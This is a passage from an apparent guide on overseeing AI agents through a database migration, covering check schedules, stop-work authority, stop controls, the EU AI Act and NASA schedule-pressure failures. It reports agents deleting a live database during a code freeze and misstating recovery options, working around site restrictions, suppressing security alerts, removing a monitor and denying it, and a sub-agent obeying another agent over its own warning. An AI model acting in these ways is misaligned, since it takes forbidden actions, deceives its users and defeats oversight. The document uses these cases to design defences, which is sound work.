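The last part of that schedule is easy to work out by hand. From step 3, the user could check after each of the two remaining steps or only after step 5. The single check takes one unit. There is a 72% chance that both steps are right and the task is done. Otherwise, finding and redoing the error takes three units before the user checks again. The expected total is 2.4 units, compared with 3.1 for checking after each step. The earlier part is harder to explain. With the stated times, the equation gives a better result for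 waiting from step 2 until step 5, so the published example may depend on a detail the equation leaves out.

Checks should be closer together where the agent is unreliable and further apart where confirming is slow. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the best schedule has one check, at the end.

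### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. They also did one task in which the agent made no error.

The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because there was less to look at. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

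The benefit depended heavily on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the early checks had found nothing and little work was left to save.

The study compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, which is a weak baseline for an agent that makes a mistake in almost every task. It therefore does not show whether the schedule beats an ordinary rule such as checking after every fourth step. The simulated agent also succeeded on only 87.5% to 93% of steps in the model's settings, far below the 99.8% assumed for the deletion.

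### Why the same equation cannot price a deletion

If a company used this schedule for the migration and every step were as reliable as the deletion, it would probably check the work once, at the end. By then the agent would have deleted the old tables and emailed the customers.

The equation assumes that each step can be redone in a finite time, so it doesn't apply to irreversible steps. Setting the redo time to infinity makes the expected time of every schedule infinite, because even a check immediately after a deletion finds the mistake too late. The equation then can't be used to compare schedules.

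The company needs a check before the agent acts, but the equation only covers checks on steps the agent has already taken. Zhou and colleagues give permanently deleting a file as an example of irreversible harm and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A company could use the loss rule to decide which irreversible steps need a hold, then use the equation to space out checks on the work between holds.

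Maintenance engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, divides a breakdown into two stages, in which a defect first becomes detectable and the machine later fails. Engineers call the gap the delay time, and an inspection can prevent the failure only during it.

The length of the gap depends on who is looking. Wang gives the example of a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car might have seen the rust weeks earlier.

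In the migration, the fault that skips customers without a postcode appears at step 2 and causes permanent damage at step 6. Someone who compares the old and new tables between the live run and the deletion can still prevent the loss, but someone who sees only the deletion command is in the driver's position. If the agent instead names the wrong table in the deletion command, the fault exists for only a moment before the damage. A comparison made the day before could not reveal it, so the hold has to cover the exact command as well as the data.

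Regular inspection works well when a defect can be found long before it causes a failure. In one of Wang's examples, a plant develops two defects a day, and most take weeks to cause a failure. Each inspection finds 70% of the defects present. Inspections and failures each stop the plant for 30 minutes. Wang concludes that a weekly inspection keeps downtime lowest, because more frequent inspections stop the plant too often and less frequent ones allow too many failures.

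Computer engineers have a formula for work that can be redone. Programs that run for days on large machines save their progress at intervals, so that after a crash they lose only the work since the last save. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives a version named after Young. If each save takes time *C* and stops the program, and crashes are *μ* apart on average, the best interval is:

*T = √(2Cμ) + C*

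If a save takes 5 minutes and the machine crashes every 10 hours, the program should save about every 82 minutes. If crashes are ten times rarer, the best interval is about 250 minutes, only three times as long. Because the interval depends on the square root of the time between crashes, a bad estimate of that time has a fairly small effect on the schedule. The loss rule has no square root, so an error of the same size can reverse its result.

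### When an input is wrong by a factor of ten

The next table repeats the calculation for the deletion at a catch rate of 13.6%, with other inputs changed.

| Change | Benefit | Cost | Does the hold pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $54 | $35 | Yes |
| *q* or *L* ten times lower | $5 | $35 | No |
| *q* or *L* ten times higher | $544 | $35 | Yes |
| *q* and *L* both ten times higher | $5,440 | $35 | Yes |
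| *c* ten times higher | $54 | $305 | No |
| *w* ten times higher | $54 | $80 | No |

A company can measure *c*, *f* and *w* within a few weeks by timing reviews and counting how often people stop safe work. It can estimate *d* with practice holds that contain planted faults. A wrong guess about *d* can be expensive. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. Both assumed rates are far above the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for single commands.

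The chance of a rare disaster is much harder to measure. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten incidents in which agents had destroyed data, and ran two coding agents on them without approval prompts. In nine of the ten, each agent completed 27 sessions without doing harm. But 27 clean sessions are compatible with a true rate of harm as high as about 10%, which is 50 times the value assumed for the deletion. To be reasonably sure that *q* is below 0.002, a company would need about 1,500 runs without a mistake.

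In the tenth incident, both agents did harm in every session because neither noticed that a placeholder had passed the user's own check for the real file. An agent's average error rate can therefore be very low while its rate in a particular trap is close to 100%. In the migration, *q* might be tiny for most customer databases but very high for one that contains customers without postcodes.

Counts of past accidents can miss cases, and when accidents are rare they give only a rough estimate of the true rate. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. A set of transcripts that the search had missed contained a fourth. Even if the search had been complete, three cases in 141,000 would be compatible with a true rate about three times higher or five times lower than the observed rate.

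The size of the loss is also uncertain, because most companies have never lost their customer database and have no record of what it would cost. The estimate should include harm to customers, which the company may not have to pay for and is likely to underestimate. An average can also mislead. Under the rule, a 1-in-500 chance of losing $200,000 is equivalent to a certain bill of $400, but a small company that the loss would bankrupt has good reason to pay much more than $400 to avoid the risk.

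A company that cannot estimate *q* can compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose the true value is either 0.0002 or 0.02. At the lower value, an unnecessary hold wastes about $30 per migration. At the higher value, leaving out the hold costs about $509. The hold is then worth having if the company thinks there is more than about a 1-in-18 chance that the higher value is right. For machines whose chance of failure is unknown, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a more cautious "minimax" schedule, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost.

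This reasoning is safe only when applied to a few steps. An anxious company could imagine a high *q* for almost any tool call and add a hold before each one, which would lower the catch rate for all of them. It is usually easier to judge which mistakes would be very damaging than which are likely, so the company should probably choose its holds by *L* first. For the migration, it would place them before the live run, the deletion and the email.

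## Who may call a halt, and whether the agent then stops

Holds before the live run, the deletion and the email protect the migration at those moments, but problems can also arise between them. A support worker might notice at 11 pm that customers can't log in while the agent is still converting tables. The company should decide beforehand whether that worker may stop the agent, and the worker needs a control that actually stops it.

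### One decider, or anyone who sees a problem

An organisation can give the power to stop work to one designated person or to everyone involved. A designated person knows the whole job and answers for the result, so work seldom stops by mistake. But that person may be asleep, and whoever sees the danger loses time looking for them. If anyone may stop the work, the person closest to the problem can act at once. However, work then stops by mistake more often, and each person may assume that somebody else will speak up.

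Many organisations let a lot of people stop the work but only a few restart it. In the launch poll for Artemis II, any one "no-go" kept the countdown from resuming, and only the launch director could decide to proceed. A mistaken stop usually just delays the work, whereas a mistaken restart can cause the harm people were worried about. Restarting also requires more information, because one bad reading is enough to justify a stop, but whoever restarts the work has to know the state of all of it.

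Toyota's assembly plants are the best-known example. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line keeps moving while the two look at the problem. If they solve it before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops at a fixed position, by which point workers at the other stations have finished their tasks.

At Toyota's Kentucky plant, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line, according to Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study. Most pulls therefore took only a little of the team leader's time. This requires Toyota to employ enough team leaders to answer every call quickly.

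In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM factory in California as a joint venture. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, recalled that GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give the workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it would give them the obligation to stop it. Quality improved sharply with largely the same workforce. But Toyota also changed the training, the organisation of the work and the management, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from letting workers stop the line.

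### Authority that people don't use

The US offshore oil and gas regulator wrote the same combination into its rules in 2013. Operators must give all personnel the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone who is told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility may decide that work can resume, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

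A written right to stop work may do little in practice. Transocean's crews had stop-work authority when the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, 46% of crew members surveyed a few weeks earlier felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

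The people in charge that day had misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. Nobody used the authority to stop the work, perhaps less out of fear than because they saw no danger.

Airlines have tried to solve both problems through training. In 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. The crew knew fuel was getting low but didn't warn him forcefully enough, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines then developed crew resource management, the training in speaking up that the US veterans' hospitals later borrowed for surgery. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better afterwards, but they could not establish whether it made flying safer.

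People may seldom use a stop even when the rules require it, as aircraft landings show. In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing, climbs away and tries again. Airlines typically require one if the aircraft is badly off its planned speed or path close to the runway, and many let either pilot call for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, found that crews went around in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. Most of the other 97% ended in a normal landing, which probably taught crews that they could ignore the rule. Crews may also hesitate because a go-around has its own risks.

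A company that has run an agent a hundred times without anyone calling a halt can't tell from that alone whether the agent is reliable or the staff are reluctant to stop it. The company could ask staff about near misses, or run a practice session with a planted fault and see who speaks up.

### The price of adding more people

The loss rule for a single hold can be extended to several people. Suppose that each of *n* people has a chance *d* of catching a dangerous step and a chance *f* of stopping a safe one, and that they judge independently. If any of them can stop the work, the combined catch rate *D* and false-stop rate *F* are:

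*D = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ*

*F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Five people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous steps (the rate for Anthropic's testers) and each stop 2% of safe ones (an invented figure) would together catch 52% of the dangerous steps and stop 9.6% of the safe ones. Given the earlier expected loss of $400, they would save the company about $207 per migration before the cost of false stops. If a false stop costs $50, that cost is about $5 per migration. If each false stop takes the website offline and costs $5,000, it is about $479, and the company loses money by letting all five stop the work. The company breaks even when a false stop costs roughly $2,200.

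The real benefit would probably be smaller because people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same faults. Still, the calculation may explain why the cord works at Toyota, where a false alarm does very little harm.

The company could therefore build two controls. One sends the agent a request to finish the table it is converting and then wait, and anyone on the staff may use it. The other cuts off the agent's access immediately, and only a few trained people may use it, because it can leave the data half-converted.

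### Who should be able to stop the migration?

Different parties are likely to notice different problems, so they need different powers.

| Party | What they might notice first | Suitable power |
|---|---|---|
| The operator who started the agent | The agent has strayed from the task | Stop the whole run |
| The owner of the affected system | The live database is slow or returning errors | Cut the agent off from that system |
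| An outside party, such as a customer | An account has vanished | Report it to someone on duty, who can hold the run while checking |
| A monitoring program | The agent has changed more records than planned | Hold the run until a person looks |
| Another agent | Two tables disagree | Stop its own work and ask for a hold |
| The agent itself | Its instructions conflict | Stop its own run and ask for help |

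The operator and the owner may work in different departments. If the sales department runs the agent and the database team maintains the database, the database team should be able to shut the agent out of it without asking sales, much as the Eastern Range could say no to a launch without NASA's agreement.

Outsiders are less able to call a halt because they may not know that an agent has acted. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know until Anthropic told them more than 11 weeks later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A company can make outside complaints more useful by having its agents identify themselves and give a contact who can pause the run. Letting outsiders stop the agent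 directly would be unwise, since anyone could then sabotage its work.

An agent's objection is of little use if it goes only to the agent causing the problem. In one of two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent delegated part of its work to a sub-agent. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that the sub-agent warned against silencing safety alerts but suppressed them when the main agent ordered it to. The harness could instead send such a warning to a person and hold the run until someone answers.

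Agents sometimes stop themselves. Anthropic assessed the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems and found that in some cases the models had tried to stop the task. But Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions even after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. A company should make it easy for an agent to stop and ask, but it can't rely on the agent to do so.

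### Who may restart, and what silence means

The natural choice to approve a restart of the migration is the head of the database team, or a deputy who also has no stake in the launch date. Before approving it, that person should know why the run stopped and what state the data are in. They should also report their findings to whoever called the halt, because staff who never hear back may not call one next time.

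If someone changed a script or restored a table during the halt, the company also has to repeat the checks that depended on it.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can block a conversation if the agent may have misread its instructions. Developers have no general way to resume a blocked conversation. OpenAI tells them not to retry the work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what they wanted. If this happened during the migration, a new run would have to start from a written record of which tables the agent had converted.

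Silence can mean several things, and the company needs a default for each.

| What happens | Default |
|---|---|
| Nobody answers a request to delete the old tables | Do not delete them |
| Nobody answers a question about a trial on a copy | Go ahead and tell the team |
| The monitoring program goes quiet during the live run | Finish the current table, then hold |
| Nobody answers a request to restart | Stay stopped |

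Failing closed is the right default for the deletion, since the old tables can wait until morning, but a poor one when doing nothing also causes harm. For example, an agent might notice that a disk is failing and ask to move the data to a sound one. If nobody answers, leaving the data in place is more dangerous than moving it, so the company might authorise the move in advance.

Nights are easier to cover if the company decides in advance what happens when nobody responds. AWS advises developers to set a time limit on each review request, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The migration agent might alert the engineer on call, try a second engineer after ten minutes, and hold if neither has responded after another ten. The engineer on call only needs the authority to stop the run, not to restart it, so a fairly junior person can take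 the night shift.

The company could also avoid the problem by letting the agent write and test the scripts overnight, then starting the live run when the database team is at work.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them while they are in use.

According to the list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that leaves a customer database half-converted would arguably not meet that requirement.

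Under an extra rule, anyone using a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. As in a launch poll, one person's doubt is enough to prevent the action.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026), which adds that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards.

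The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that moves a shop's customer records would probably fall outside it, but one that ranks job applicants could fall within it. Article 14 also does not specify who may restart a system or what should happen when nobody answers, so a company that complies with it must still decide both.

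### Three cases in which agents went past a limit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted his live database anyway (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Dhaka Stream reported that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

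According to SFist (2025), Lemkin's instructions to pause all changes were clear. But the agent could still write to the database, so the freeze depended on the model following those instructions. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, the agent answered that it had "panicked". That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

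The agent also wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. After a halt, people should therefore check the backup system, not the agent, to find out what can be recovered. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and acknowledged the problem with changes during a freeze.

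On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action during tests and internal use. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in others it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

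Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access works whatever the model does, so it also covers the cases that training doesn't prevent.

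OpenAI's two incidents involved the monitoring itself. On 3 October 2026, an agent repairing a testing system suppressed alerts to the company's security team. A researcher had earlier told it not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them.

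OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to match a reference version removed the program's monitor, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The instruction became looser when the agent passed the job to a sub-agent. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

Neither run stopped automatically. Zorz notes that only OpenAI's highest severity level alerts the security team immediately, and neither incident received that rating. OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent launched other software with monitoring switched off, so the company was still monitoring the agent but not that software.

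OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer, Auto-review, to block attempts to disable this monitoring. It also plans to automatically shut down any kind of workload that lacks adequate monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. The company in the migration needs the same protection in either case, because nobody would receive an alert if the agent disabled its monitoring and carried on.

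All three companies reported or confirmed these failures, but none said how many runs went as intended, so the cases don't give a failure rate.

### Building a stop that works

A program outside the agent, like the commit adapter in *Guarded Commits*, should hold the password to the live database. Such a program is often called a gateway, and AWS recommends enforcing an agent's limits there, before the agent can act. In a code freeze, an administrator would set the gateway to refuse every change. An agent that misread an instruction still could not change the database, unless it had another route to it.

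Blocking new commands may not stop one that is already running. Many database programs leave existing connections open after an administrator changes the password, and some keep running a long command even after the program that sent it has shut down. The stop control therefore also has to cancel running commands and close open connections.

The stop signal should also bypass the model. If someone types "stop" into the chat, the model may not read the message until the current tool call has finished, and must then interpret it. A control in the harness or gateway doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

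OpenAI's monitoring guide describes several limits on automatic stopping. It works with only some of the methods developers can use to connect to OpenAI's models. With others, the developer can receive an alert but the conversation continues, and the system doesn't cover one older interface at all. Because the monitor runs in parallel with the agent, a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Even an alert that the request has been paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block. Developers have to check their own records to find out whether the work has stopped.

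A halt must reach everything the agent has started. If the main agent has given each of the 12 customer tables to a different sub-agent, stopping only the main agent could leave all 12 sub-agents running. The agent may also have scheduled a job for midnight. The gateway could give every sub-agent and scheduled job a temporary pass tied to the same run, so that cancelling the run cancels all the passes. Anything without a valid pass should not be able to change the database.

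Regular drills show whether all this works. The team could start a migration on a copy of the data, have the engineer on call stop it without warning, and measure how long the data keeps changing. If the agents change 50 records a second and take four minutes to stop, they will change another 12,000 records after someone calls the halt. The drills should include a sub-agent and a scheduled job, and some should take place at night.

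Even a well-rehearsed stop is too slow for some steps. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so the company still needs a hold before such a deletion.

### When stopping halfway is worse than finishing

Before each take-off, airline pilots work out V1, the highest speed at which they can still reject the take-off and stop on the runway. Above it, they normally continue even if an engine fails, because the aircraft would probably run off the end of the runway if they tried to stop.

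The live run in the migration has a similar point. Suppose the company takes its website offline for an hour while the agent converts the 12 tables, at five minutes each. After 35 minutes, with seven tables converted, someone calls a halt. If the run stays where it is until morning, the website has to stay offline all night, because the old version of its software can't use the seven converted tables and the new version needs the other five to be converted too.

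Putting the website back online in this state could be even worse, because customers would place orders that exist in some tables but not in others, and restoring the backup later would erase them.

The team can either finish the run or undo it. Let *N* be the number of tables, *c* the time it takes to convert one and *u* the time it takes to undo one. After *k* tables, finishing takes *(N − k) × c* and undoing takes *k × u*. The two are equal when:

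*k = N × c / (c + u)*

If undoing a table takes as long as converting it, finishing is faster than undoing once more than six tables have been converted. With seven converted, finishing takes 25 minutes and undoing takes 35. If undoing a table takes twice as long as converting it, finishing is faster once more than four have been converted.

How urgently the team needs to stop the agent also depends on the harm it would do by continuing. If someone called the halt because the migration scripts skip customers without a postcode, the team shouldn't put the website online with the new tables. Finishing the run would do no lasting harm, because the old tables still hold every customer, but it would waste time the team could spend undoing it. If the agent is writing to the wrong database, however, it does more damage every minute, and someone should cut off its access immediately, even partway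 through a table.

The agent can make the ordinary halt safer by converting each table in a single transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either in full or not at all. If the agent is halted partway through a table, that table stays as it was. The end of each table becomes a natural place to stop, like the fixed position on Toyota's line. However, the website still can't run on a mixture of old and new tables.

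The company should write down the crossover point before the live run and name the person who will choose between finishing and undoing. It also needs instructions that an engineer can follow without the agent, because if the agent is the reason for the halt, someone else will have to convert the last five tables or restore the first seven.

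## Keeping schedule pressure from overriding a hold

Even if every stop control works, colleagues may talk the person deciding at a hold into going ahead. Suppose the customer migration is two days late and sales has promised the new website for Monday. The comparison before the deletion shows that 40 customers are missing from the new tables. The head of the database team can refuse, but colleagues argue that the 40 are probably old test accounts, that the last migration had a similar mismatch and went fine, and that nobody has shown that any are real.

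People at NASA and its contractors accepted similar arguments before two fatal shuttle flights and a crewed test flight that nearly went badly wrong. Investigators later questioned many of those involved, which produced unusually detailed evidence of how a deadline can gradually weaken a hold.

### Challenger: engineers had to prove the launch unsafe

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep the gas in, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and that morning was much colder than at any earlier shuttle launch.

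NASA already had a hold for the O-ring problem before the Challenger accident. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, an O-ring failed to seal on a 1985 flight and gas damaged its backup. NASA then placed a launch constraint on later flights, which someone had to resolve or waive before each launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

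On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at liftoff might be about 26°F. In a teleconference that evening, they recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had the worst leak of soot past a seal. But a flight at 75°F had leaked too, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify how much danger the cold added.

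Mulloy rejected the argument, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly testified that a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without asking the engineers to vote, and Thiokol recommended launching.

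Lund later told the Rogers Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Earlier reviews had always required Thiokol to prove that it was ready. The engineers could not have met the new standard. As the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out at the hearing, most of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight, so nobody could have proved that a cold joint always fails.

When the data are this thin, neither side can prove its case, and the side that has to prove it loses. A fairer test compares the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the chance that going ahead causes a loss *L*, and waiting costs *w* but prevents the loss, it is better to wait when:

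*p > w / L*

If another day's delay costs the company $5,000 and a wrong deletion costs $200,000, someone who objects to the deletion needs to show only a 2.5% (1-in-40) chance that it is a mistake.

Thiokol could still have stopped the Challenger launch, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice, but it changed that advice under pressure. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had suggested telling more senior managers about the concern, but the manager above Mulloy decided not to. The Commission concluded that the senior managers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

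### Columbia: a date that belonged to another mission

The shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. The damage let in hot gas during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked some of the decisions before the flight to a deadline more than a year away. NASA was due to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. The date was realistic when managers set it in 2001, but by late summer 2002, after several delays, NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it.

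NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 launch date. Each month the shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's administrator, and typically more than half of their slides covered the days of slack left before that launch.

Columbia was not flying to the station, but NASA planned to refit it for station flights as soon as it returned, so a problem with Columbia could now delay Node 2.

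In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another flight. NASA had classified earlier known losses from that area as anomalies, but this time managers chose a less serious label. They set the deadline for an answer after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would stay on that area, but the Board found that it had come off on about 10% of all missions. Linda Ham attended the review that accepted the argument for flying. Later, while leading the management team during Columbia's flight, she wrote that the argument "was lousy then and still is".

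It is hard to say how much the date mattered. Senior managers denied undue pressure, while staff described plenty of it. The Board believed the staff, but concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. NASA had already been flying with foam losses for two decades, so the deadline cannot be the whole explanation.

By December 2002, the managers expected Node 2 to launch one to two months late, yet they kept the target date and accepted extra risk to try to meet it.

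### Starliner: more than 30 launch dates

In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the space station on its first crewed flight, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA brought the capsule home empty that September, and the two astronauts returned unharmed in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

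NASA released an investigation report in February 2026. The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The Space Review's *We failed them* says that a planned launch was less than six months away for 41 months of a five-year period before the flight, so the team spent about two thirds of that time in what should have been final preparations. The investigators blamed this "persistent proximity to launch" for stress, fatigue and a loss of trust among the staff (SpaceQ, 2026).

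The evidence for fatigue comes largely from people's later accounts, and nobody measured whether their judgement had declined. Psychologists also disagree about how real such effects are. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce a related finding, that self-control weakens with use, and found little or no effect.

But repeated attempts are dangerous even if nobody gets tired. Suppose the agent asks every evening for permission to delete the old tables, nothing has changed, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of refusing each time. If the decisions are independent, the reviewer has a 41% chance of approving at least one of five requests, and a 96% chance of approving at least one of 30. A reviewer who remembers the earlier refusals should do better, but one who inherits the job from a colleague may not. The system should therefore keep a refused request closed until someone records what has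 changed.

The burden of proof was reversed again with Starliner. While the astronauts were at the station, some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, argued that the capsule should have been "no-go" for the return until engineers knew how to keep the failures from recurring, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

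Witnesses also told the investigators that the managers judging the launch, in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA acknowledged that its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

Hindsight may have made the pressure look clearer than it was. Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the same safety panel at first commended NASA's handling of the mission. NASA also refused to bring the astronauts home on Starliner, even though some people argued for it.

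### How exceptions become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the Challenger teleconference and the years before it, and found a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw unexpected damage to an O-ring, analysed it and concluded that there was still enough margin to fly. When the next flight returned safely, they came to treat that amount of damage as normal and judged somewhat worse damage against it. On her account, people mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe, rather than knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

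The official investigation was harsher. According to NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, the Rogers Commission found that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what he saw as an exercise of power, in which managers with authority overrode engineers who had none.

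Vaughan's account fits the six waivers better, because nobody had to be bullied into signing them, while Perrow's fits the teleconference better, because the engineers said clearly that the launch was dangerous and were overruled. The two problems need different remedies. An outsider can compare the latest exception with the original limit, which people inside may have forgotten, but this comparison does little to help an engineer whose managers have heard the warning and want to go ahead anyway.

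The Columbia investigators applied Vaughan's term to the foam. Starliner's history looks similar, since thrusters had failed on both of its uncrewed flights. Aerospace America quotes Isaacman as saying that the investigations of those flights often stopped before finding the root cause or accepted a problem as an unexplained anomaly.

The original criterion for the migration was zero unmatched customers, but the team might accept two the first time because they really are test accounts. When the next migration has nine, someone recalls that a few are usual. By the time a migration has 40, nobody checks them.

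### Fixing the criteria early and leaving slack

Thiokol's engineers had no criterion written in advance to rely on. Mulloy objected that there was no launch criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of the launch.

A written rule was not enough to protect the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle's original design requirements said that the tank must not shed debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. NASA kept the requirement but gradually came to classify violations as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to safety.

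The company should therefore set the criteria when it approves the migration plan and treat any later loosening, including a change of label, as a waiver. If the criterion is that no customers are missing, nobody should be able to meet it by reclassifying 40 missing customers as "inactive". The company should also specify in the criteria that an unknown result counts as a "no".

Slack in the schedule makes it easier to obey the criteria. Suppose the migration has three holds, each with an independent 10% chance of finding a problem that takes two days to fix. With no spare days, the company has a 27% chance of missing its date. With two spare days, the chance is about 3%. Built-in holds provide this kind of slack in a countdown.

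Slack also failed before the Columbia accident, because managers used it up. When delays left no spare days, managers planned work over the holidays, added shifts and cut back some testing to regain time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA praised workers for each extra day they found, which made it hard for anyone to say that a date was impossible. The board recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, with regular checks on whether the deadlines were adding risk. But *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described the agency as under dangerous pressure again three years after the accident, this time to finish the space station by 2010.

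In the migration, the company should reserve the two days for problems found at a hold, so that nobody can use them to add a feature. The sales department should announce a date only after the live run has succeeded, or at least announce one that allows for the two days.

### Waivers that need another signature and run out

Mulloy could waive a constraint he had imposed himself, so he didn't have to convince anyone else. Requiring a second signature from someone with no stake in the launch might have brought the O-rings to senior managers' attention.

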